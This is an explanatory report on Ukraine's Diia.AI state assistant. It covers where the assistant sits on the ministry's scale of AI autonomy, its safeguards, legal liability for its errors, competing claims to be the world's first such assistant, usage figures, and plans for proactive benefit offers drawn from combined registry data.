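The recommendations are inconsistent about Diia.AI. The summary table lists it at level III, next to a tool that analyses public procurement and sends alerts, but the chapter on level II presents it as Ukraine's example of an AI assistant and mentions the income certificate. *Delegate the routine to AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's announcement of the recommendations, also calls it an assistant and defines assistants as systems that do only what the user explicitly asks. A month later, when Diia.AI reached the app, the ministry called it a "national AI agent".

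The recommendations came out before the app launch, when the income certificate was the only document Diia.AI could issue, so neither rating can reflect experience with residence extracts or traffic fines.

### Which level fits each service

The income certificate fits level II best. In the chapter on level III, an agent receives a goal, such as organising a trip, and makes its own plan. It books the flight, hotel and transfer on different sites, and looks for another flight if the airline cancels the first. For the certificate, Diia.AI's language model only has to pick the service and the period, and Liquio then follows steps that developers set in advance.

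It is unclear whether the user has to confirm the order for an income certificate. If they don't, the service has one feature of level III, because the system acts without separate approval. But asking for that exact document is a form of approval. The recommendations describe a similar case, in which someone asks Gemini to book a meeting for 10 o'clock tomorrow and the meeting appears in their calendar. They use it to show that assistants are gaining some features of agents.

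The residence extract for an adult is a clearer case of level II, because the user selects a person before Diia issues the document. The extract for a child is too, because the parent ticks the name.

Traffic fines are harder to place on the scale because Diia sends the notice without a request, which looks like level III or above, but the notice may be a fixed message from ordinary software. The scale has no level for automation without AI, since at level 0 a person does everything. If the model only answers the driver's questions about the fine, its part is level I. It would be closer to level III if it determined the timing and content of notices by itself.

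Advice about subsidies or grants is also level I, because the user decides what to do with it. On the public evidence, Diia.AI mostly works at levels I and II, so the level III rating is too high.

### Permission to read, draft and execute

The chapter on level III also divides an agent's permissions into three kinds. An agent with permission to read can search and view data without changing anything. An agent with permission to draft can prepare a letter or an order, which a person checks before it goes out. An agent with permission to execute can make payments, send messages or change data, within limits.

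Diia.AI reads records, such as a user's tax group or insurance, and executes orders for certificates and extracts. These orders produce a document without changing the register. Public descriptions include no clear example of the assistant drafting an application for the user to check. For a damaged home, that would mean preparing the compensation claim for the owner to review, but in May 2026 the assistant only explained how to apply.

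The recommendations are stricter about money, but inconsistent. In one example, an agent makes payments of up to 500 hryvnias automatically and needs confirmation for larger ones. An agent with this limit could pay a 340-hryvnia speeding fine by itself, but not a 1,700-hryvnia one. The same chapter also bars agents from confirming any payment without an authorised person's explicit consent. Diia.AI meets this stricter rule, because the driver has to press a button to pay either fine.

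### Safeguards at level III

If Diia.AI did belong at level III, it would need several safeguards. The table compares the main ones with public information about Diia.AI.

| Safeguard | Publicly documented for Diia.AI? |
|---|---|
| Alerts that tell a supervisor about risky or unusual behaviour | No. A guardrail blocks suspicious messages, but there is no description of alerts to staff |
| A record of the agent's actions | Only in part. The portal saves the user's text history, and Trembita logs exchanges with registries |
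| A way to stop the system | No description specific to Diia.AI |
| Confirmation before payments | Yes. The driver presses the payment button |

The ministry may have safeguards that it has not described. In its April announcement, it listed five rules for working with AI, including an immediate shutdown mechanism. It said it already applies "these approaches" in practice and gave Diia.AI as the example, but did not explain who could stop the assistant or when they would.

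There is better evidence that someone monitors users' requests. The team added a filter in response to the attacks that dev.ua reported, so it must have examined requests at some point. But a team that notices a pattern of attacks could still miss one wrong order, especially when the document arrives within minutes.

The missing record of actions matters most when something goes wrong. A useful record would keep together the user's message, the instruction the model wrote and Liquio's result. If someone received a certificate for the wrong months, staff could see whether the user had typed the wrong dates or the model had misread them. The recommendations advise keeping and backing up such records whenever an assistant's or agent's actions may have legal consequences. This advice would apply to Diia.AI at either level, since its extracts and certificates are official documents.

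### Responsibility under the recommendations

Responsibility also depends on the level chosen. In the summary table, the user who confirms an action is responsible at level II, and the supervisor is responsible at level III. In the chapter on level III, however, the responsible person is the owner of the process. In that chapter's example, a company's sales agent gives a customer the wrong price. The company cannot legally defend itself by blaming the robot, and must honour the price or compensate the customer.

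Diia.AI behaves like a level II system, but the level II rule on responsibility suits it badly. That rule makes sense for professionals, such as a lawyer who approves a contract that AI has drafted. Someone ordering an income certificate cannot see the instruction the model wrote and may not know what a correct certificate looks like. The state chose the model, designed the process and decided which services the assistant could start, so it is fairer to hold the state responsible, as the level III rule would.

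The recommendations do not name the owner of Diia.AI's process. The ministry is the obvious candidate because it owns Diia, but responsibility may depend on where the error began. If the taxpayer register contains the wrong income, the Tax Service should correct it because it keeps that register. If the register is right but the model picked the wrong months, the fault is in Diia.AI. The ministry could then try to recover any cost from its suppliers, depending on contracts that are not public.

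For more autonomous agents, the recommendations add that an organisation's share of responsibility usually grows with its control over the system and its knowledge of the system's limits. By warning that Diia.AI "is still learning", the ministry tells users to be careful, but it also shows that it knew the assistant could make mistakes, which would tend to increase its share of responsibility.

### Responsibility under Ukrainian law

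Ukraine has no dedicated AI law yet, so general law applies. Because an AI agent is not a legal person, liability falls on the people and organisations behind it. Article 56 of Ukraine's constitution gives everyone the right to compensation from the state for harm caused by unlawful decisions, actions or inaction of public bodies. Under Article 1173 of the Civil Code, the state owes this compensation even if the public body was not at fault.

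These rules probably apply more clearly to a wrong document than to wrong advice. An extract or certificate is an official document, so a person who lost money because of an error in one could point to a specific act by a public body. They would still have to prove the loss and its cause. If a bank refused a loan because a certificate covered the wrong months, the state might reply that the applicant could have noticed the dates and ordered another one within minutes.

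Suppose instead that Diia.AI wrongly tells a veteran that he does not qualify for a grant, and he misses the deadline. He would have to persuade a court that a chat answer counts as an action by a public body, that it was unlawful, and that he would otherwise have received the grant. The ministry could argue that the answer was only information and that the official conditions were available elsewhere. The outcome is hard to predict.

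The portal's own rules provide for AI help, which is one point in the veteran's favour. According to 112.ua's *Cabinet allowed the use of artificial intelligence in «Diia»*, government decree No. 693 lets users receive support from AI as well as from people. This makes it harder for the state to deny responsibility for what the assistant tells them.

### Whether the recommendations bind anyone

The recommendations are not legally binding, even on the ministry, although the existing laws they cite, such as the data protection act, are. The recommendations describe some safeguards as mandatory, but a user could not win a case merely by showing that Diia.AI lacked one of them.

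The ministry plans to follow its recommendations with a law modelled on the EU's AI Act. That Act mainly requires chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with AI. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* explains that systems that assess eligibility for benefits can count as high-risk, with much heavier duties. Diia.AI suggests benefits but leaves the decision to bodies such as the Pension Fund, so it would probably fall under the lighter rules. That could change if it began to decide applications. The OECD's review, which covers developments up to June 2025, advises Ukraine to set up a permanent central body to define standards for government AI and monitor its risks.

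### What a user can do

Errors in the order itself are the easiest to fix. Users should check the name, address and period before sending a document to anyone, and order another if something is wrong. If the mistake is in the register, a new document will repeat it, so they have to ask the body that keeps the register to correct it. The data protection act gives people the right to demand changes to inaccurate personal data, and the recommendations state that an organisation using an AI agent must still answer such requests.

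Users can mark bad advice as "ineffective" in the chat, according to the OECD database's entry on *Diia.AI*, but this is not a formal complaint. They can also contact Diia's customer support, where an AI consultant handles most enquiries and staff handle the rest, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). A complaint about one AI may therefore go to another first. Someone who has lost money should ask for a person and complain in writing.

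It is also wise for users to save the conversation in case they later need to prove what the assistant told them. When a deadline or a large sum is at stake, they should check the answer with the body that makes the decision before relying on it.

### Is Diia.AI the world's first?

When Fedorov's team showed Diia.AI to Zelenskyy on 1 September 2025, the headline on the President of Ukraine's website called it the world's first AI assistant providing government services. UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* quotes the ministry as arguing that Estonia, Singapore and Great Britain already had assistants, but only Ukraine's delivered services in the chat. In the same article, Zelenskyy more cautiously called it "one of the world's first".

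Later endorsements add little independent evidence. The OECD database repeats the claim in an entry that Ukraine's own contact point submitted. On 4 November 2025, the World Records Book gave Diia.AI "First Time" and "Inventions" certificates at the WINWIN Summit in Kyiv, according to UNN's *World Record*. Fedorov was among the recipients, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Breaks New Ground*. Neither account explains how the organisation compared Diia.AI with assistants in other countries.

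Diia.AI also won a Best Cases Award at the European Commission's SEMIC conference in 2025. The award was for one category, "Technologies for People", according to Digital State UA's *Diia.AI Named Europe's Top GovTech Solution for Citizens*, although the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine's article on *Diia.AI* describes it as recognition as "Europe's best govtech solution". Vienna's WienKI project won another Best Cases Award at the same conference, according to Intelligent CIO Europe's *Vienna's WienKI wins EU award for advancing secure AI in public administration*. The awards recognise innovative uses of new technology, and a project can deserve one without being the first of its kind.

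The Albanian assistant Diella is the most serious challenge to the claim, and the ministry left Albania out of its comparison. Diella launched on the e-Albania portal on 19 January 2025, more than seven months before Diia.AI. At first it answered questions, and Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that it would perform services within months, according to A2 CNN's *"Diella", Rama presents the new virtual assistant with voice and image* (2025). By September 2025, 36,000 documents from the portal carried Diella's digital seal, according to the Albanian Government (2025). NDTV describes the assistant as issuing stamped documents itself.

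If people ordered those documents by asking Diella, Albania was probably first. But they could also have ordered them through ordinary menus, with the portal then adding the seal. The Albanian government's figures do not show which happened. To settle this, one would need to know what users typed and which software acted on it, and the same details matter for Diia.AI.

On 10 March 2026, the technology company Kakao (2026) and South Korea's interior ministry launched a pilot "AI National Secretary" that issues certificates and books public facilities in the messaging app KakaoTalk. Lee reports for DigitalToday that Naver, another Korean company, launched its own version at the same time. Kakao's users initially had to move to a separate service to finalise a booking, according to Asia Business Daily's *Just Say 'Issue My Certificate'*. The South Korean launches came six months after Diia.AI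 launched on the Diia portal, but two months before it launched in the app.

Kazakhstan began delivering services through chat later than Ukraine but then expanded much faster. Its eGov AI assistant appeared in August 2025, shortly before Diia.AI, but it only explained services, according to eGov.kz's *New version of the eGov Mobile application is now available* (2025). The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT* (2026) reports that a year later, people could obtain 50 services through a newer chat, eGov GPT, and officials planned to add at least 150 more by the end of 2026. The chat had already delivered more than 20,000 services.

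Diia.AI was among the first national assistants to turn a chat request into an official document, and may have been the first, depending on what Diella could do before September 2025. The ministry's claim that only Ukraine offered this was out of date by March 2026. By August, Kazakhstan's chat offered far more services than the four Diia.AI had in May.

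## How many people used Diia.AI, and what was added by December 2026

The ministry counts Diia.AI's users separately on the portal and in the app, and press reports sometimes confuse the two. About 350,000 people used the assistant on the portal in its first eight and a half months. In its first month in the app, it reportedly had 3 million users.

### Users on the portal

In the first two weeks after the launch on 1 September 2025, 20,000 people sent the assistant 64,000 messages, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. By the end of September, more than 35,000 people had used it and it had issued more than 1,000 certificates, according to dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"*. Digital State UA gives the same numbers but calls the certificates "official documents", although the chat could issue only income certificates.

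In March 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported more than 200,000 users and 6,000 certificates in an article based on comments from Tsvok, then the ministry's chief AI officer. Two months later, at the summit where he announced the app launch, Borniakov reported more than 350,000 users and around 2 million messages, according to glavnoe.in.ua's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services* (2026). The article doesn't mention the portal, but these can't be app figures because the app's assistant opened only that day.

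### Users in the app

Valeriia Koval, a deputy minister of digital transformation, said that 100,000 people had used the assistant in the Diia app in its first 24 hours, and almost 2 million in two weeks. She gave these figures in an interview with RBC-Ukraine published on 4 June 2026.

The two figures that the press repeats most are harder to trace. razomua.media reported a million users about a week after the launch without citing a ministry statement. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) attributes the 3 million figure to the ministry but doesn't say when or where the ministry gave it. Both figures are consistent with Koval's, so they are probably genuine.

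| Date | Where | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks of September 2025 | Portal | 20,000 users, 64,000 messages | Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine |
| Late September 2025 | Portal | Over 35,000 users, over 1,000 certificates | dev.ua |
| March 2026 | Portal | Over 200,000 users, over 6,000 certificates | RBC-Ukraine |
| 14 May 2026 | Portal | Over 350,000 users, about 2 million messages | Borniakov, in glavnoe.in.ua |
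| 15 May 2026 | App | 100,000 users | Koval, on the Diia app |
| About 21 May 2026 | App | 1 million users | razomua.media |
| About 28 May 2026 | App | Almost 2 million users | Koval, on the Diia app |
| Mid-June 2026 | App | 3 million users | EconoTimes |

If the figures are right, the app gained about a million users in each of the first two weeks and another million over roughly the next two. Interest was slowing by mid-June, as one would expect after a well-publicised launch. EconoTimes still cited the first-month figure in November, so it is unclear how many people have kept using the assistant.

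The 3 million people who used Diia.AI in the app are one in eight of the 24 million who have the app. The 350,000 who used it on the portal are about one in twenty of the portal's nearly 7 million users, and that number took far longer to reach. The app made the assistant much easier to find. The app and portal totals should not be added together, because many people use both.

By May 2026, the AI consultant in Diia's customer support had handled over a million requests from almost 900,000 people, according to razomua.media. These people contacted customer support and may never have opened Diia.AI.

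### What counts as using it

None of these statements defines "user". The word could mean anyone who opened the chat, anyone who sent a message, or only those who obtained a service. In the app, the assistant automatically posts a notice in the chat when a fine arrives, so if the ministry counts every account whose chat contains a message, the total includes drivers who ignored the notice.

The Ukrainian verb Koval used, *skorystalysia*, means that people made use of the assistant, which would normally exclude anyone who only received a notice. But the verb is also common in publicity and may not reflect how the ministry's software counts users. RBC-Ukraine's summary of the interview said the assistant had "helped" 2 million Ukrainians, but Koval's figures don't show that.

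Message counts are a better guide to activity. The average portal user sent 3.2 messages in the first two weeks and 5.7 by May 2026. That is enough for a short conversation, although a few heavy users could have raised the average a lot. Koval gave no message count for the app.

Some of this activity was testing. Koval encouraged people to "simply chat" with the app's assistant, because each conversation would help improve it. Someone who only tested it with a trick question would still count as a user under most definitions.

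### Three certificates for every hundred users

The portal figures include both users and certificates for two dates. In late September 2025, there were 1,000 certificates for 35,000 users, or 2.9 per hundred. By March 2026, there were 6,000 for 200,000, or 3.0 per hundred. People who joined between those dates ordered certificates at almost the same rate as the first users, so curious visitors in the first month don't fully explain the low rate.

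At least 97% of users therefore left without a document, and probably slightly more, because some people may have ordered several. Most of them could not have got what they needed in the chat anyway, since it issued only one type of document. They may have wanted advice about another service or to see what the assistant could do. Some may have wanted a certificate and given up. Based on these figures, people used Diia.AI on the portal mainly to ask questions, though the figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

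The chat also accounted for only a small share of the certificates. At the rate of early 2025, the portal would have received roughly 700,000 applications between September 2025 and March 2026, and the chat's 6,000 certificates would be less than 1% of that. Demand may have been lower in the autumn, but even if it was half as high, the chat's share would be under 2%.

On release day, a quarter of income certificate applications came through the chat. At the early 2025 daily rate, that would be about 900 applications, close to the total number of certificates the chat had issued by the end of September. Either most of that month's certificates came on the first day, or fewer people than usual applied that day. Either way, the chat's share fell steeply afterwards. People who knew they needed an income certificate evidently kept using the web form.

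There is no comparable figure for the app, because Koval did not say how many extracts the chat had issued or how many fines people had paid through it. EconoTimes writes that 3 million people used the agent "to generate records and pay fines", but it is very unlikely that every user completed a service. At the portal's rate, 3 million users would have produced about 90,000 documents. The app's rate may well be higher, since the app offers more services and sends drivers a payment link without being asked, but it would have to be more than 30 times higher for the EconoTimes statement to be literally true.

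### The load on the system

Before the portal launch, the engineers expected about 150,000 requests a month. About three weeks after the launch, they could see that the number would reach 300,000, Ovcharenko said in an interview summarised by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. The later total of 2 million messages over eight and a half months averages about 235,000 a month, which is between the two figures. "Requests" and "messages" may not be the same unit, because one message can cause several requests to the model or to Diia's other software.

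Ovcharenko expected an "enormous" load on the app if even 25% of its users tried the assistant. About half that share did in the first month. If each sent 3.2 messages, as the first portal users did, the app would have handled nearly 10 million messages that month, about 40 times the portal's monthly average.

It is hard to tell how well the system coped. Koval's interview and the press reports on user numbers don't mention outages, failed requests or waiting times, but a ministry announcing record use has little reason to mention brief problems. Two million people used the assistant in two weeks, which suggests it was not down for long.

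razomua.media made a different complaint a week after the launch. It pointed out that the ministry published figures on reach and speed but not on the share of errors, and had not explained how someone could appeal against a decision by the agent. In an ordinary product a mistake is a technical bug, it argued, but in a government service it can have legal consequences for a particular person. It predicted that an independent audit would become a political question if the ministry expanded the list from three services to dozens by the end of 2026.

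The expansion was much slower than that. Koval said in June that new services would come gradually and that the priority was collecting feedback and improving the existing ones. RBC-Ukraine asked her when the portal's chat would issue documents other than the income certificate, and she answered that the next big improvement would be voice.

### Voice on the portal

In July 2026, the portal added voice conversations with Diia.AI. The user presses a sound-wave button on the home page or in an open chat and asks a question aloud, and the assistant answers aloud. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine says that noise cancellation lets people use the feature in loud places, and that the wave on the screen responds to their intonation.

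Voice handles the same requests as the text chat, so it adds no new services. In a July column for the news site 24 Kanal, Koval gave the example of a user who tells the assistant in Diia that they want a criminal record extract, and the system opens the page where they can order it. The user doesn't have to search for the page but still has to complete the order.

The ministry made the feature for people who find it hard to type or read from a screen. Koval mentions older people, people with impaired sight and people on the move. In РБК-Україна's *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026) ("The era of AI agents"), Kyslyi, who succeeded Tsvok as chief AI officer, also names the first two groups and says voice is critically important for them.

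Hearing the answer is an improvement for a blind user, but other parts of the process remain visual. Users must log in and allow voice in the settings before they can use it, and an income certificate still arrives as a file. Someone who needs help with those steps may still need help with the whole service. None of the three accounts mentions tests with blind or older users or gives the number of people who have used voice.

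Officials have been less clear about the app. Koval writes in the column that users can "already" ask the app's assistant by voice to check their traffic fines, bring up a child's birth certificate, share a vehicle registration certificate or donate to the armed forces. But in September Kyslyi described voice in the app as still to come, and according to EconoTimes, the ministry said in an October update that it was aiming for the end of 2026. Koval may have been describing typed commands. Bringing up or sharing a certificate is also simpler than issuing one, because the app can already hold the document.

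### Credit reports in the chat

The one clear addition to the list of documents after May was the credit report. In a column for 24 Kanal on 26 September 2026, Kyslyi called it a recent feature of the assistant in Diia. A credit report lists a person's current and past loans and the lenders that have asked about that person. It comes from the Ukrainian Bureau of Credit Histories, a credit bureau, rather than from a state registry.

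Previously, a person had to find the bureau's own service, log in and enter their details. Now they can write "Get my credit history" in the chat, and the process continues as follows:

1. Diia checks whether the user can have a free report, which is available once a year.
2. It takes the user's verified tax number from its own records, so the user doesn't have to type it.
3. It sends the request to the bureau.
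4. The finished report appears in the chat as a PDF.

The assistant tells users who have already received their free report for the year when they can order the next one. Kyslyi says it may later send a reminder.

He credits the AI agent with the "lion's share" of this work. As with the income certificate, the language model probably only has to recognise the request, and ordinary software does the rest. This would be safer, because a model that looked up the wrong tax number could expose someone else's debts.

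Kyslyi writes that data from the registries or the bureau never goes out "in open form", which is weaker than promising that it never goes out. The bureau receives the user's details only when the user asks for a report.

The service is useful to anyone about to apply for a loan, and more useful to people who suspect that a fraudster has borrowed in their name. After getting the report, they still have to dispute the loan themselves.

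By early December 2026 there was no sign of a further document in the chat. On 1 December, 24 Kanal listed three services that the ministry planned to add to the Diia app and portal over the winter: payment of tax debts, transfers from foreign cards to Ukrainian banks, and access to some digital services for foreigners. 24 Kanal did not present any of them as a function of Diia.AI.

### The plan to suggest services from registry data

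Officials have promised proactive services since the first month, but only some of their examples depend on the user writing to the agent first. Tsvok told RBC-Ukraine that if a person writes "I've had a baby", the agent will list the paperwork and offer to apply for a BabyBox, the state's package for newborns. In the version Koval described in her June interview, the parents write nothing. The system detects that someone has registered a birth, an AI agent identifies the available support, and Diia offers the parents eMaliatko, a service that combines several applications for a new child.

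Oksana Ferchuk, who became minister in July 2026, committed the ministry to the second kind. In an August interview with Економічна правда about her plans for the ministry and Diia, she said that "the state has certain knowledge about a person", such as that they are studying or have a particular social status. Since the ministry also knows which programmes exist, Diia could offer people what is available to them, according to Finance.ua's summary of the interview. Diia would also suggest payments, according to InternetUA's summary. The first such service was due by the end of 2026.

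People already receive notices of fines without asking, but these are simpler because a fine is one record about one person, and the software only has to deliver it. To suggest a benefit, the software must compare what the registries hold about a person with the conditions of each programme. Suppose a grant is open to students under 25 from displaced families. Diia would need the person's age, enrolment and displacement status, which different bodies may hold, and would have to check that they had not already applied.

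Fixed rules can make that comparison more reliably than a language model would, because staff can check the rules and the same facts always produce the same result. The model would be useful for explaining the offer and answering questions. Ferchuk did not say how the ministry would divide the work between rules and the model. The ministry also had not decided how the offers would look. She thought ordinary push notifications might be intrusive, so the team planned to test several formats.

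The service does not seem to have launched by early December. 24 Kanal did not include it among the three services it listed for the winter, although a list of highlights doesn't rule out a launch. The ministry's deadline was the end of the month.

### Objections to combining the data

The case for the plan is strong. People miss out on support because they don't know it exists, and a chat that only answers questions can't help them if they don't know to ask. The state already holds the information, and Ukrainian law bars it from asking people for the same facts twice.

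But a system that looks for unclaimed benefits has to combine facts from separate registries, for millions of people who never asked it to. A university needs to know that someone is enrolled, and a social security office needs to know that they have a disability, but neither needs both facts. European data protection law generally requires organisations to use data only for the purpose they collected it for, so the ministry would need a clear legal basis for the new use.

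Software that finds everyone who is owed a payment could also be used, with different rules, to find people with unpaid debts. That might also be legitimate, but people who agreed to hear about benefits would not necessarily have agreed to have their debts checked.

Errors would be harder to notice than in the chat. If a register is out of date, the person gets no offer and may assume they don't qualify. Offers can also reveal information that a person may have kept private, because anyone who picks up their locked phone could see a message about disability support.

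The ministry has not answered these objections directly, and its closest response is a general safeguard. The Ukrainian site Fraza reported in June 2026 that Diia users would soon get a push notification whenever a state body or official looked up their registry data, along with the reason. The notifications rely on a new monitoring system in Trembita, which records requests between the registries. The ministry says every Ukrainian should know who looks at their information and why.

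Such notices would help guard against an official who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity, but they suit automatic matching less well. If Diia regularly checked 24 million people against a list of programmes, it would have to either notify all of them each time, in which case most would soon stop reading, or leave automatic checks out of the notices. A notice also comes after the lookup, too late for the person to refuse it. Asking users beforehand whether Diia may search for benefits for them, and in which registries, would meet more of the objections. Ferchuk's published remarks don't say whether people will have that choice.
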